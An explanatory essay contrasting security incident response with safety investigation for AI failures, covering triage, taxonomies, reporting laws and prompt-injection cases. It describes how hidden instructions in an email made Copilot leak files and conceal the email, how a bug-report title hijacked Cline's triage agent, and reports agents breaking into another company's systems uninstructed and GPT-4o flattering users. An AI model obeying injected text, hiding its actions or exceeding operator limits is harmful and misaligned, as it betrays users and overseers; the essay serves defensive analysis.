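# Security incident response and AI failures that have no attacker

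## What security incident response assumes, and how a safety investigation differs

Security incident response deals with attacks on computer systems that are already under way. Responders find the attack, stop it, remove the attacker and restore the systems. The purpose of a safety investigation, such as one that follows an air crash, is to work out why something failed so that others can avoid the same failure. Organisations that run AI systems need both, because sometimes a person attacks or exploits the system, and sometimes it fails because of how its makers trained, designed or configured it, without any hostile act.

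In 2024 hackers working for the Chinese state broke into American telecommunications companies to steal customers' communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) lists the campaign, codenamed Salt Typhoon, among 44 that the US government has attributed to foreign states. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it, because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Nobody had tampered with it. OpenAI blamed its own training, which had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. The phone companies had intruders to remove, whereas OpenAI had to correct a training method, and other developers using similar user feedback had a reason to hear about the problem.

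### What a security team does

The current US guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published it in April 2025 as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It defines an incident broadly enough to include an employee accidentally breaking a security policy, but all seven examples it gives begin with an attacker.

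CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives the detailed procedure for federal civilian agencies in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). The steps are roughly to detect, analyse, contain, remove the intruder, recover and review.

Detection mostly means sifting through alerts, which can number in the thousands or even millions a day. In the 2012 edition of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced by Revision 3, NIST acknowledged that a crashed server or an altered file may come from human error, but advised responders to suspect an incident anyway and act accordingly. NIST reasoned that if an office loses its internet connection every twelve hours, the staff will diagnose the problem in the same way whatever the cause. This reasoning works for a dead connection but less well for a chatbot that has begun giving dangerous medical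 advice, because the repair depends on whether someone is feeding it hostile inputs or the last training run changed it. CISA's incident playbook covers only confirmed malicious activity and excludes incidents "believed to result from unintentional behavior only."

Once the team thinks it has an intruder, it reconstructs what the intruder did. Nearly all the questions CISA wants answered are about the intruder: how they got in, how they keep control, which accounts they hold, and whether data has left. Most of these questions don't apply if nobody got in. Responders copy disks and memory and gather logs, carefully enough that the material could be used in a prosecution. They also look for a root cause, which here means the conditions that let the intruder get in and operate.

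Containment, which means cutting off the intruder's access, is the part of incident response most shaped by the assumption of an opponent. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), issued jointly by the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists several well-meant mistakes. Blocking the intruder's server straight away is one, because the intruder can easily switch to a new server and the defenders lose sight of the intruder's activity. Resetting a few passwords is another, because the intruder probably holds several. Even pinging the intruder's machine can reveal that the defenders have noticed the break-in, and an intruder who knows this may hide their tracks or set off ransomware. So responders sometimes leave a known intruder in place while they map the whole break-in. NIST warned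 that such delay is dangerous, since the intruder can use the time to reach other systems, and CISA treats it as a risk to weigh.

Waiting can make sense against an attacker who watches and adapts. A faulty model update does neither, and observing it quietly prolongs the harm to users. An AI agent that works against its instructions is a harder case, since it may react to what its operators do. For AI incidents, Microsoft advises stopping the harm first, by disabling a feature, applying a filter or throttling access, while the investigation continues.

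Removing an intruder is difficult because a careful one leaves several ways back in. CISA tells agencies to account for all of these before they start, then to rebuild the infected machines and watch for re-entry. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announces software for drawing up the plan, with a database of countermeasures that responders choose from according to the adversary's techniques. Eviction assumes that the intruder is separate from the system and can be removed from it. A fault that training has spread through a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is part of the system itself, so steps such as resetting passwords do not affect it.

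Recovery also assumes that a sound version existed before the break-in, because administrators restore clean backups. OpenAI could similarly restore an earlier version because its fault had arrived with an update. If a fault was there from the beginning, restoring an older copy does not remove it.

In the last step, review, CISA asks agencies to hold a "hotwash", a meeting to check that the root cause is gone, find gaps in policy and training, and tune the sensors to the techniques the intruder used. This step most resembles a safety investigation, but NIST described learning as both one of the most important parts of incident response and "the most often omitted".

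### Traces, names and secrecy

An indicator of compromise is a trace that shows a known attacker was present, such as the address of a server they used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Paine et al. (2023) rank these traces in *Indicators of Compromise* by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A file's fingerprint, or hash, is computed from the file's exact contents, so it is precise, but an attacker can get a new one just by recompiling the code. Internet addresses and domain names take a little more effort to replace. An attacker's tools and ways of working are the hardest to change, and also the hardest for defenders to identify. Even easily changed traces are useful, because defenders can share them with little effort, and one found by a single victim may protect thousands of organisations from the same attacker.

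A malfunction gives defenders little to put on such a list. Another developer whose model may have the same fault needs an account of the training choices that led to it, which can't be turned into firewall rules.

Attribution is the attempt to establish who carried out an attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, US investigators examine the techniques, malware and servers used, combine this evidence with what government and industry know about an attacker's motives, and then state how confident they are. High confidence means they believe the attribution beyond reasonable doubt and see no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations remain possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but leaves significant gaps. Private security firms have generally avoided naming states and instead give the attacking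 group a codename.

Security people disagree about how far a victim should go to identify the attacker. NIST told incident handlers that identifying the attacking machine can be "futile" and can distract them from limiting the damage. In CISA's (2025) draft update of the national response plan, released for comment, the response phase includes the law enforcement work of attributing an incident and holding the perpetrators accountable. The two positions are largely compatible, because a victim can restore service while a government pursues the perpetrators, and both assume that there is an attacker.

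Responders also work in secret because they assume there is an attacker. The intruder may be reading the victim's email, so responders telephone each other or use a separate channel. CISA warns agencies against submitting malware samples to a public analysis service, where the attacker could spot them. Nelson and colleagues recommend that only authorised staff see incident records, because they can contain details of exploited flaws and of users who may have behaved improperly. Federal agencies must notify CISA within an hour of determining that they have an incident, but voluntary sharing tends to stay within a closed group, such as an industry's information sharing and analysis centre. Colour labels (the Traffic Light Protocol) set how far a recipient may pass the material on.

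Secrecy about software flaws has a time limit. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes, because announcing the flaw immediately would alert attackers to it before anyone could fix it. Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find such flaws, works to a 90-day disclosure deadline until the end of 2026. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. Full technical details generally wait another 30 days after the patch to give users time to install it.

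Governments encourage coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In July 2026, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies published joint guidance on running a disclosure programme, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). Of all computer security practices, this one is the most like a safety investigation, because it ends in publication. But it assumes a defect that the maker can patch within weeks, and many faults in AI models don't fit that description.

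### How air accident investigators work

The model for safety investigation is civil aviation. Its rules are in *Annex 13* (2001), issued by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and revised several times since. The sole objective of an investigation is "the prevention of accidents and incidents", not to apportion blame or liability, according to SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), which quotes the annex. British law has an almost identically worded rule under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

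Besides the wreckage, investigators examine flight recordings, maintenance files, weather, the crew's training and working hours, and how the airline was run. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the countries that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft all have a role, and a country that lost many citizens may appoint an expert, who can visit the scene, see the factual information released by the state leading the investigation, and receive the final report.

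The 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, illustrates why safety investigations look for causes at many levels. The captain of a KLM jumbo jet began his take-off without clearance and struck a Pan Am jumbo that was still on the runway. An inquiry into guilt could have stopped there, but the Spanish investigators also recorded fog, radio messages that blocked each other at the critical moment, loose wording between crew and tower, a crew anxious about exceeding its legal duty hours, and a small airport crowded with flights diverted by a bomb at another airport. These contributory causes range from the cockpit up to national rules on working time. Blaming the captain, who died, would have changed little. The wider findings helped bring in standard radio phrases, which reserve the word "take-off" for the clearance.

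The lead state then publishes the report, so that any airline or manufacturer can act on it. Annex 13 restricts the disclosure of some records, including witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. A state may release these for other purposes only if its authorities judge that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Accident investigators keep such records from courts and newspapers so that future witnesses will talk, whereas a security team keeps its records from the attacker. Schemes for reporting near misses also rely on confidentiality to encourage people to come forward. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976, and it removes the reporter's identity before adding a report to its database. The concept of "just culture" addresses how far such protection should extend when someone was reckless.

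*Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, an article in the journal *Air and Space Law*, argues that the no-blame rule, together with independence, gives investigators the chance to review crucial evidence. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can count the witnesses who would otherwise have kept quiet. The rule still allows police and courts to pursue a negligent airline through their own proceedings.

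| | Security response | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get the attacker out and limit the damage | Prevent the next failure, wherever it might happen |
| Who is told | People who need to know, then authorities and trusted partners | The parties to the inquiry, then everyone |
| Evidence kept | Logs, copies of disks and memory, traces of the attacker | Recordings, witness statements, records of design, upkeep, training and management |
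| Question asked | How did they get in, and are they still here? | Which conditions together let this happen? |
| When it is finished | Systems are running again and no new sign of the attacker appears | The findings are public |

The last row on the security side is less reliable for AI. With ordinary software, responders can replay the input that caused the problem, and if the problem is gone, the fix works. Microsoft points out that a model may give a harmful answer to a prompt one day and a different answer to the same prompt the next. Training data, later fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents may all have contributed, and investigators may rule out some of these without ever isolating a single defect. Microsoft advises responders to proceed without certainty and monitor for longer after each fix, an approach air accident investigators would recognize.

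NIST is considering what to add about AI to its incident response guidance. Slides from May 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), list three parts AI can play in an incident: a victim or target, a deceiver, or a force-multiplier for attackers or defenders. None of these covers a model that fails without an attacker. That is a fair boundary for cybersecurity guidance, but an organisation with only that guidance has no procedure for failures like GPT-4o's.

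### Terms for AI incidents

An *attack* is a deliberate act against an AI system that compromises its security or makes it act against its operator or user, such as using a stolen password to copy a company's model. *Misuse* is the use of a working system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing fake letters from a bank. A *malfunction* is unintended harmful behaviour caused by training, design, configuration or the setting in which the system runs, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

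A *latent flaw* is a weakness that exists in a system before an incident and does no harm until something triggers it. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so an email assistant that can send messages on its own has such a flaw from the start. It may work for months without trouble until a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's files, and the assistant follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The result is a *mixed-cause incident* because it required both the stranger's deliberate act and the existing flaw. The term also covers incidents that appear to have one kind of cause but turn out to have another, such as when a chatbot's sudden abusiveness looks like sabotage but results from a careless configuration change.

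Read strictly, the definition covers much ordinary hacking, since intruders usually exploit some weakness. The AI cases differ in how much of the problem remains after the security team has done its job. A company can evict an intruder and patch the hole they came through, but blocking the stranger who wrote the hidden text leaves the assistant just as vulnerable to the next such message.

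## Sorting an AI incident into attack, misuse, malfunction or mixed cause

Triage is the first sorting of an incident by kind and urgency, and it determines who takes charge and what they do. With AI systems, responders usually have to do it before anyone knows the cause. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that these systems are so complicated that it can take weeks to understand why one went wrong. Brennen therefore recommends that organisations write a short-term containment plan for those weeks before they deploy an AI system.

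In the first hours, responders typically have a complaint or an alert, some logs and a list of recent changes. Complaints matter because monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Whatever cause they suspect, responders need to save the model version, its instructions, the logs and any documents it had retrieved before anyone repairs the system. Rolling back to an older version can destroy the evidence needed to tell an attack from a fault. Brennen wants every response policy to cover the custody of affected systems and data, a procedure for reproducing the incident, and guidance on when to keep watching a system and when to step in.

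### Questions that separate the kinds

Suppose a retailer's customer service assistant starts approving refunds that break the store's rules. Engineers can send ordinary refund requests to a copy of the assistant that has no access to real accounts, repeating each request many times because a model's answers vary. If the copy approves bad refunds on these requests, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions, so the company removes the assistant's access to the refund tool and hands the case to the engineers who built it. If only certain messages cause the problem, responders keep those messages and find out who sent them.

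Checking whether a model also fails on clean inputs does not conclusively show whether an attacker was involved. A model can misbehave on clean inputs because an attacker poisoned its training data. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on a system for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Researchers added malicious training samples at a rate of 8% and changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients. Conversely, an assistant that fails only on odd messages may be failing on honest users' messages because they are written in a style its developers never tested.

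Responders also ask what changed shortly before the trouble began. The model version may be new, or someone may have edited the assistant's instructions or given it a new tool. If staff made the change and can explain it, they can undo it and see whether the bad refunds stop. A change that nobody in the company can explain is a reason to call the security team at once, check who has access and replace passwords and keys. The timing can be a coincidence, though, because a customer may discover a way to trick the assistant in the same week as an update. The change may also be outside the company, for instance on a web page that the assistant reads.

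Because a wrongly approved refund always benefits somebody, investigators learn more from how the gains are spread than from whether anyone gained. If most of the money went to a handful of accounts opened last week, fraud staff should freeze those accounts and look for links between them. Refunds scattered among long-standing customers suggest a malfunction. This test works poorly for an attacker who only wants to embarrass the company. It can also make opportunists look like attackers, since customers who notice the fault may request more refunds.

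Responders need to know whether the AI system was the target, as when a customer tricks the assistant into paying out money, or the tool, as when a fraudster has it write to another company's customers. The security team handles the first case as an attack. The second is misuse, and the provider examines the fraudster's account to find out what they produced and who received it. An incident can be both, as when a criminal jailbreaks a model, defeating its developer's safeguards, to make it write malware for use against a third party.

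### NIST's two categories

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes dividing such incidents into two categories. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, for example through prompt injection, model theft or data poisoning. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from an AI system's use or failure when its security properties remain intact.

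NIST planned one workstream to update its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and another to produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. The closing discussions at its workshop, which more than 400 people attended, followed the same division. The agency published a report on the workshop in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61, its incident response guidance, and exploring new resources for model developers. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use for AI.

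The proposal gives failures like GPT-4o's flattery a place in federal planning, but it puts criminal misuse and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in one class. Its examples of misuse and malfunction include a person using a model to help make a bioweapon, a state running cyber operations through several accounts, and sycophancy that encourages users' delusions.

Misuse and malfunction need nearly opposite handling. When someone seeks a model's help with a bioweapon, the provider closes the account, preserves evidence for the police and says little in public, because the person may adapt to what it discloses. When a model hallucinates, there is nobody to tip off, and users and other developers benefit from hearing about the problem early.

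Merging the two kinds of incident can be defended because procedures for evicting intruders help little with either, and responders can often see the harm long before they can establish anyone's intent. That may be enough for an agency deciding which guidance to write, but a response team would still have to separate the two kinds on the first day of an incident.

The line between attack and misuse is also inconsistent. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they list training an uncensored copy of a model by distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers) as misuse. Siva Kumar and colleagues treat copying a model through ordinary queries as an attack.

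By October NIST had helped define a narrower category for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that get round the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent obeyed a prompt injection, or someone deliberately built a backdoor into the model, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The practices are voluntary and mainly intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

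This definition is hard to apply early on, because responders have to show that nothing the agent read contained a hidden instruction. That is much harder than showing that an instruction existed.

The agencies accept that one event can fall into two categories. An agent that breaks into another company's systems without being told to causes a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the victim. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The victim can reasonably respond as it would to any intruder. The operator is dealing with a malfunction, but it also needs to take security measures, including cutting the agent off and checking its containment before letting it resume.

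### Other ways to divide incidents

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard split machine learning failures into 11 intentional types, where an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional types, where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". They wanted to give engineers, lawyers and security incident responders a shared vocabulary, and Microsoft used the scheme to standardize how its responders classify machine learning vulnerabilities.

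Seven of the 11 attacks listed in "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" break no access rule, which is the paper's most useful detail for triage. The attacker sends queries just as a legitimate user would. The paper's example of poisoning is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, so anyone with an account could contaminate it. A security team that searches only for stolen passwords and unauthorised logins would find nothing in such a case, and should not conclude on that basis that the system malfunctioned. The paper has no obvious category for a fraudster who uses a working chatbot as it was built, which is understandable for 2019.

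Researchers at MIT sort risks by the entity that caused them (human or AI), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, applies this causal taxonomy to its records. A responder can fill in each variable independently as facts arrive. But "intentional" in this taxonomy means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. A company that deliberately programs a biased system meets that definition, so an intentional incident need not involve an attacker.

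*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts harm into six categories: attacks, misuse, AI failures, harm by design, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it is poorly suited to its setting. A Starbucks scheduling algorithm, for example, matched staff to predicted demand and left workers with unpredictable hours and pay. The Starbucks case fits a broad definition of malfunction. Harm by design fits none of the usual headings, since a system built to hurt people is working and being used as intended.

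Another scheme, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), classifies prompt injection and jailbreaking as misuse. The table compares how four schemes would classify three simple events.

| Scheme | A fraudster uses a working chatbot | Hidden text hijacks an assistant | A chatbot invents a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raunak and Cihon | Misuse or malfunction | AI under attack | Misuse or malfunction |
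| *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* | Misuse | Misuse | Unreliable output |
| Intent in the MIT taxonomy | Intentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Hoffmann | Misuse | Attack | AI failure |

Of the four schemes, only Hoffmann's keeps all three apart, though its boundaries are soft. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm, and assumes that edge cases were unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That default is sensible for a researcher counting old incidents but riskier for a responder, who may be looking at an ongoing attack.

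### Reportable incidents in law

Legal definitions mostly start from harm and group different causes together. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if this leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk is realised. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This deception counts even if it has not yet hurt anybody.

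The developer has 15 days to report any of these to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its RAISE Act. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Under the EU's AI Act, deadlines also depend on the harm. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Brennen expects some causes to take weeks to find, so a company may well have to report before it knows whether there was an attacker. Grouping incidents regardless of cause makes sense for reporting, because authorities need to hear about a death quickly. But it gives responders little help in choosing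 what to do next, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classes for AI incidents that would make triage comparable between companies.

### How often there is an attacker

Responders also need a rough idea of how common attacks are. In 2021 In-Q-Tel analysed 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021. According to Brennen, 95% of them involved no attacker, which leaves about eight that did. The incidents all predate ChatGPT's release, and few members of the public then had access to capable text and image generators.

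More recent collections look very different. The AI Incident Database shows 988 incidents sorted by intent, of which 416 (42%) are intentional. MIT, which uses language models to classify the same database, found that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation also grew, while the share involving failures of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents.

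Much of the rise from 5% to 42% is misuse rather than attacks on AI systems. The database puts 283 incidents in its domain for malicious actors and misuse and 76 in privacy and security, which includes attacks on AI systems. Even if all 359 were intentional, 57 of the 416 intentional incidents would fall outside both domains.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, gives a clearer breakdown. Misuse for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm accounts for 18.16% of its incidents and misuse for fraud and manipulation for 11.75%, about 30% together. Lack of capability or robustness accounts for 19.78% and false or misleading information for 11.08%, about 31% together. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them account for 9.09%, so attacks in the strict sense still look like a minority, though a larger one than in 2021.

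News reports are a poor sample of AI incidents because, as Hoffmann points out, journalists favour attention-grabbing cases, which probably makes misuse look more common than it is. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found a sharp rise in malicious use that accelerated between 2023 and 2025, and linked the rise to the growing visibility of cases such as deepfake sexual abuse material.

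In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Gartner analyst Craig Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal violations of company policy, including misguided AI behaviour, rather than malicious attacks. These violations also include employees sharing too much information, so the forecast covers more than AI malfunctions.

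Classification can add errors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents but grouped systems that fail, make errors or are attacked under "system failures". That suits their study of what companies tell investors, but the group's total can't be used to calculate a rate of attacks. They also noticed that the AI Incident Database lists the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as its deployers, alongside Meta. Anyone counting incidents by deployer would therefore count the intruders as operators of the system.

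Sorting incidents by cause seems manageable once the facts are known. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on answers. On the causal taxonomy, every language model tested matched the agreed answers more closely than the experts had matched each other. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, though, and the experts and models worked from finished reports, which responders don't have in the first hours.

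### A worked example

The retailer with the faulty refunds can combine a base rate with its evidence. This illustration uses a 5% starting chance of attack from In-Q-Tel's analysis and invented figures for everything else. It assumes that every incident is either an attack or a malfunction.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 such incidents are attacks and 950 are malfunctions. The retailer notices that most of the refunds went to a few new accounts. If this pattern appears in 60% of attacks and 10% of malfunctions, 30 attacks and 95 malfunctions will show it, so the chance of an attack is now 30 in 125, or 24%. Although the pattern is six times as common in attacks, most incidents that show it are malfunctions because malfunctions are much more common overall.

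Whether a 24% chance of an attack justifies a security response depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that missing an attack does 100 units of harm and that an unnecessary security response does 20, because it delays the repair and leaves customers uninformed. If *p* is the chance of an attack, the security response is worth starting when 100 × *p* is greater than 20 × (1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 20/120, or about 17%. The retailer's estimate is above that, so it starts with the security response, even though an attack is the less likely explanation.

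The engineers then reproduce the bad refunds using clean requests. Suppose they could do this in 10% of attacks and 80% of malfunctions. That leaves 3 of the 30 attacks and 76 of the 95 malfunctions. The chance of an attack falls to 3 in 79, or about 4%, so the retailer should switch to looking for the fault, ideally under rules it agreed in advance for changing course. The calculation assumes that the two findings are independent for a given cause, which may not be true.

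The result depends heavily on the starting figure. In *RiskNet*, attacks make up about 23% of the combined total for attacks, capability failures and false information. That share is probably too high for a retailer because it leaves out other malfunctions, such as discriminatory decisions. But starting from 23%, the account pattern raises the chance of an attack to 64%, and the clean reproduction then lowers it only to 18%. That is just above the threshold, so the same evidence would keep the security response going.

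The larger omission is mixed causes. The assistant may have a real fault that a few customers have found and are exploiting. The refunds would then go to a few new accounts, and the engineers would also reproduce the problem on clean requests, which is what the retailer saw.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 incidents are of this mixed kind, another 50 are pure attacks and 900 are pure malfunctions. Suppose also that the account pattern appears in 60% of the mixed cases and clean reproduction succeeds in 80% of them. The incidents with both findings are then 24 mixed cases, 3 attacks and 72 malfunctions. The chance that somebody is exploiting the system is 27 in 99, or 27%, well above the threshold. The retailer should keep the suspicious accounts frozen while its engineers repair the assistant.

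## Attacks that trigger design flaws in AI assistants and agents

When a few customers exploit a real fault in an assistant, as with the retailer's, the security team has a case about the exploit and the engineers have one about the fault. The same is true of nearly all jailbreaks and prompt injections, because one person wrote the hostile text and another built a system that would act on it.

### Two causes in one incident

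A jailbreak comes from the user. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, which makes refusal very likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a phrasing that the training did not prepare the model for can get through. In a prompt injection, the hostile text comes from a third party, and the user is usually the victim.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the text can't become a command. Language models have no such separation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes defences such as detecting injection attempts or training models to rank real instructions above text that only looks like them. All of these try to add a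 distinction between instructions and other text to a technology that lacks one. According to the agency's comments in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated, as SQL injection can be.

The agency suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider manipulates into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit. On this view, the model's powers matter more than the text it reads. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about these attacks, names three conditions for data theft: the system can reach private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft even if the attacker fools the model.

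*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives investigators a way to record two kinds of cause, system factors and contextual factors. System factors are choices in training and design, such as poor screening of inputs. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a web page containing malicious text. Together they lead to a "cognitive error", such as an agent misreading whose instructions to follow. The developer can improve the screening and the operator can block the web page, so an investigator who records only one factor will miss a possible fix. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the categories blur. For example, they count excessive tool access as contextual, although the operator chose to grant it.

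### EchoLeak, condition by condition

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they have access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending an employee one email. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

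*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email contained instructions to Copilot, but it read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot something, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Another filter should have removed the address but did not recognise its format. The employee's software then tried to load the address as a picture, and a Microsoft service on the list of approved sites passed the request to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click anything. Because the instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

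Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. The table shows what happened to each condition. The reported changes come from Reddy and Gujral, and the evidence of what remained comes from a later attack.

| What the theft needed | After the fix |
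|---|---|
| An outsider can put text in front of Copilot by sending an email | Remained, though Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages in some contexts |
| The injection filter misses the email | An updated filter can catch similar emails but not every rewording |
| Copilot may follow instructions found in material it reads | Remained |
| Copilot can read whatever the employee can read | Remained |
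| The answer can carry a disguised address that loads as a picture | Microsoft reportedly strips such links and images from incoming messages |
| An approved service passes the request to the attacker | Microsoft closed this chain, but a 2026 attack used another approved service |

The security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. The attack targeted the enterprise search feature of the same Copilot product as EchoLeak, and it required the victim to click one link on a genuine Microsoft domain. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes how SearchLeak used Bing in the role that a Teams service had in EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Between EchoLeak and SearchLeak came Reprompt, which affected the personal version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched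 it in January 2026. Within about a year, researchers had found three ways to extract users' data through Copilot products, and Microsoft had closed each one separately.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working product. Willison saw it as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral's wording is too strong, since only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. EchoLeak was new mainly because the user didn't have to click anything. Ravia (2025), writing for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, expected the technique to have other versions in other chatbots and agents, which fits Willison's view better.

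Reddy and Gujral think a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text would have stopped the attack on Copilot. They suggest labelling outside material and telling the model never to execute commands in it. The NCSC's argument counts against the label, because the model processes the label as more text. Limits that ordinary software enforces seem more reliable. For example, Copilot could answer questions about outside emails without access to internal files. This would make the assistant less useful, since people buy it to search everything together, which probably explains why the design remained after three fixes.

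### Cline, an agent with an indirect route to the release keys

Cline makes an open-source AI coding tool of the same name. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and sort bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the agent's own permissions only let it read the code and write to bug reports, but it shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly release. That job had the keys for publishing the software. An attacker could write instructions into the title of a bug report to make the agent plant files in the shared storage, which the nightly job would then load. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's permissions could have judged it nearly harmless.

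The security researcher Adnan Khan found the vulnerability and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection* (2026) lists his follow-ups as emails, a direct message to Cline's chief executive, and a last email on 7 February. He received no substantive reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

An attacker was already posting test reports on Cline's GitHub page on 31 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the incident. Khan had tried his attack only on a copy of the project, where Claude ran the planted command every time. In Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said that another person found his demonstration on his test page and used it against Cline.

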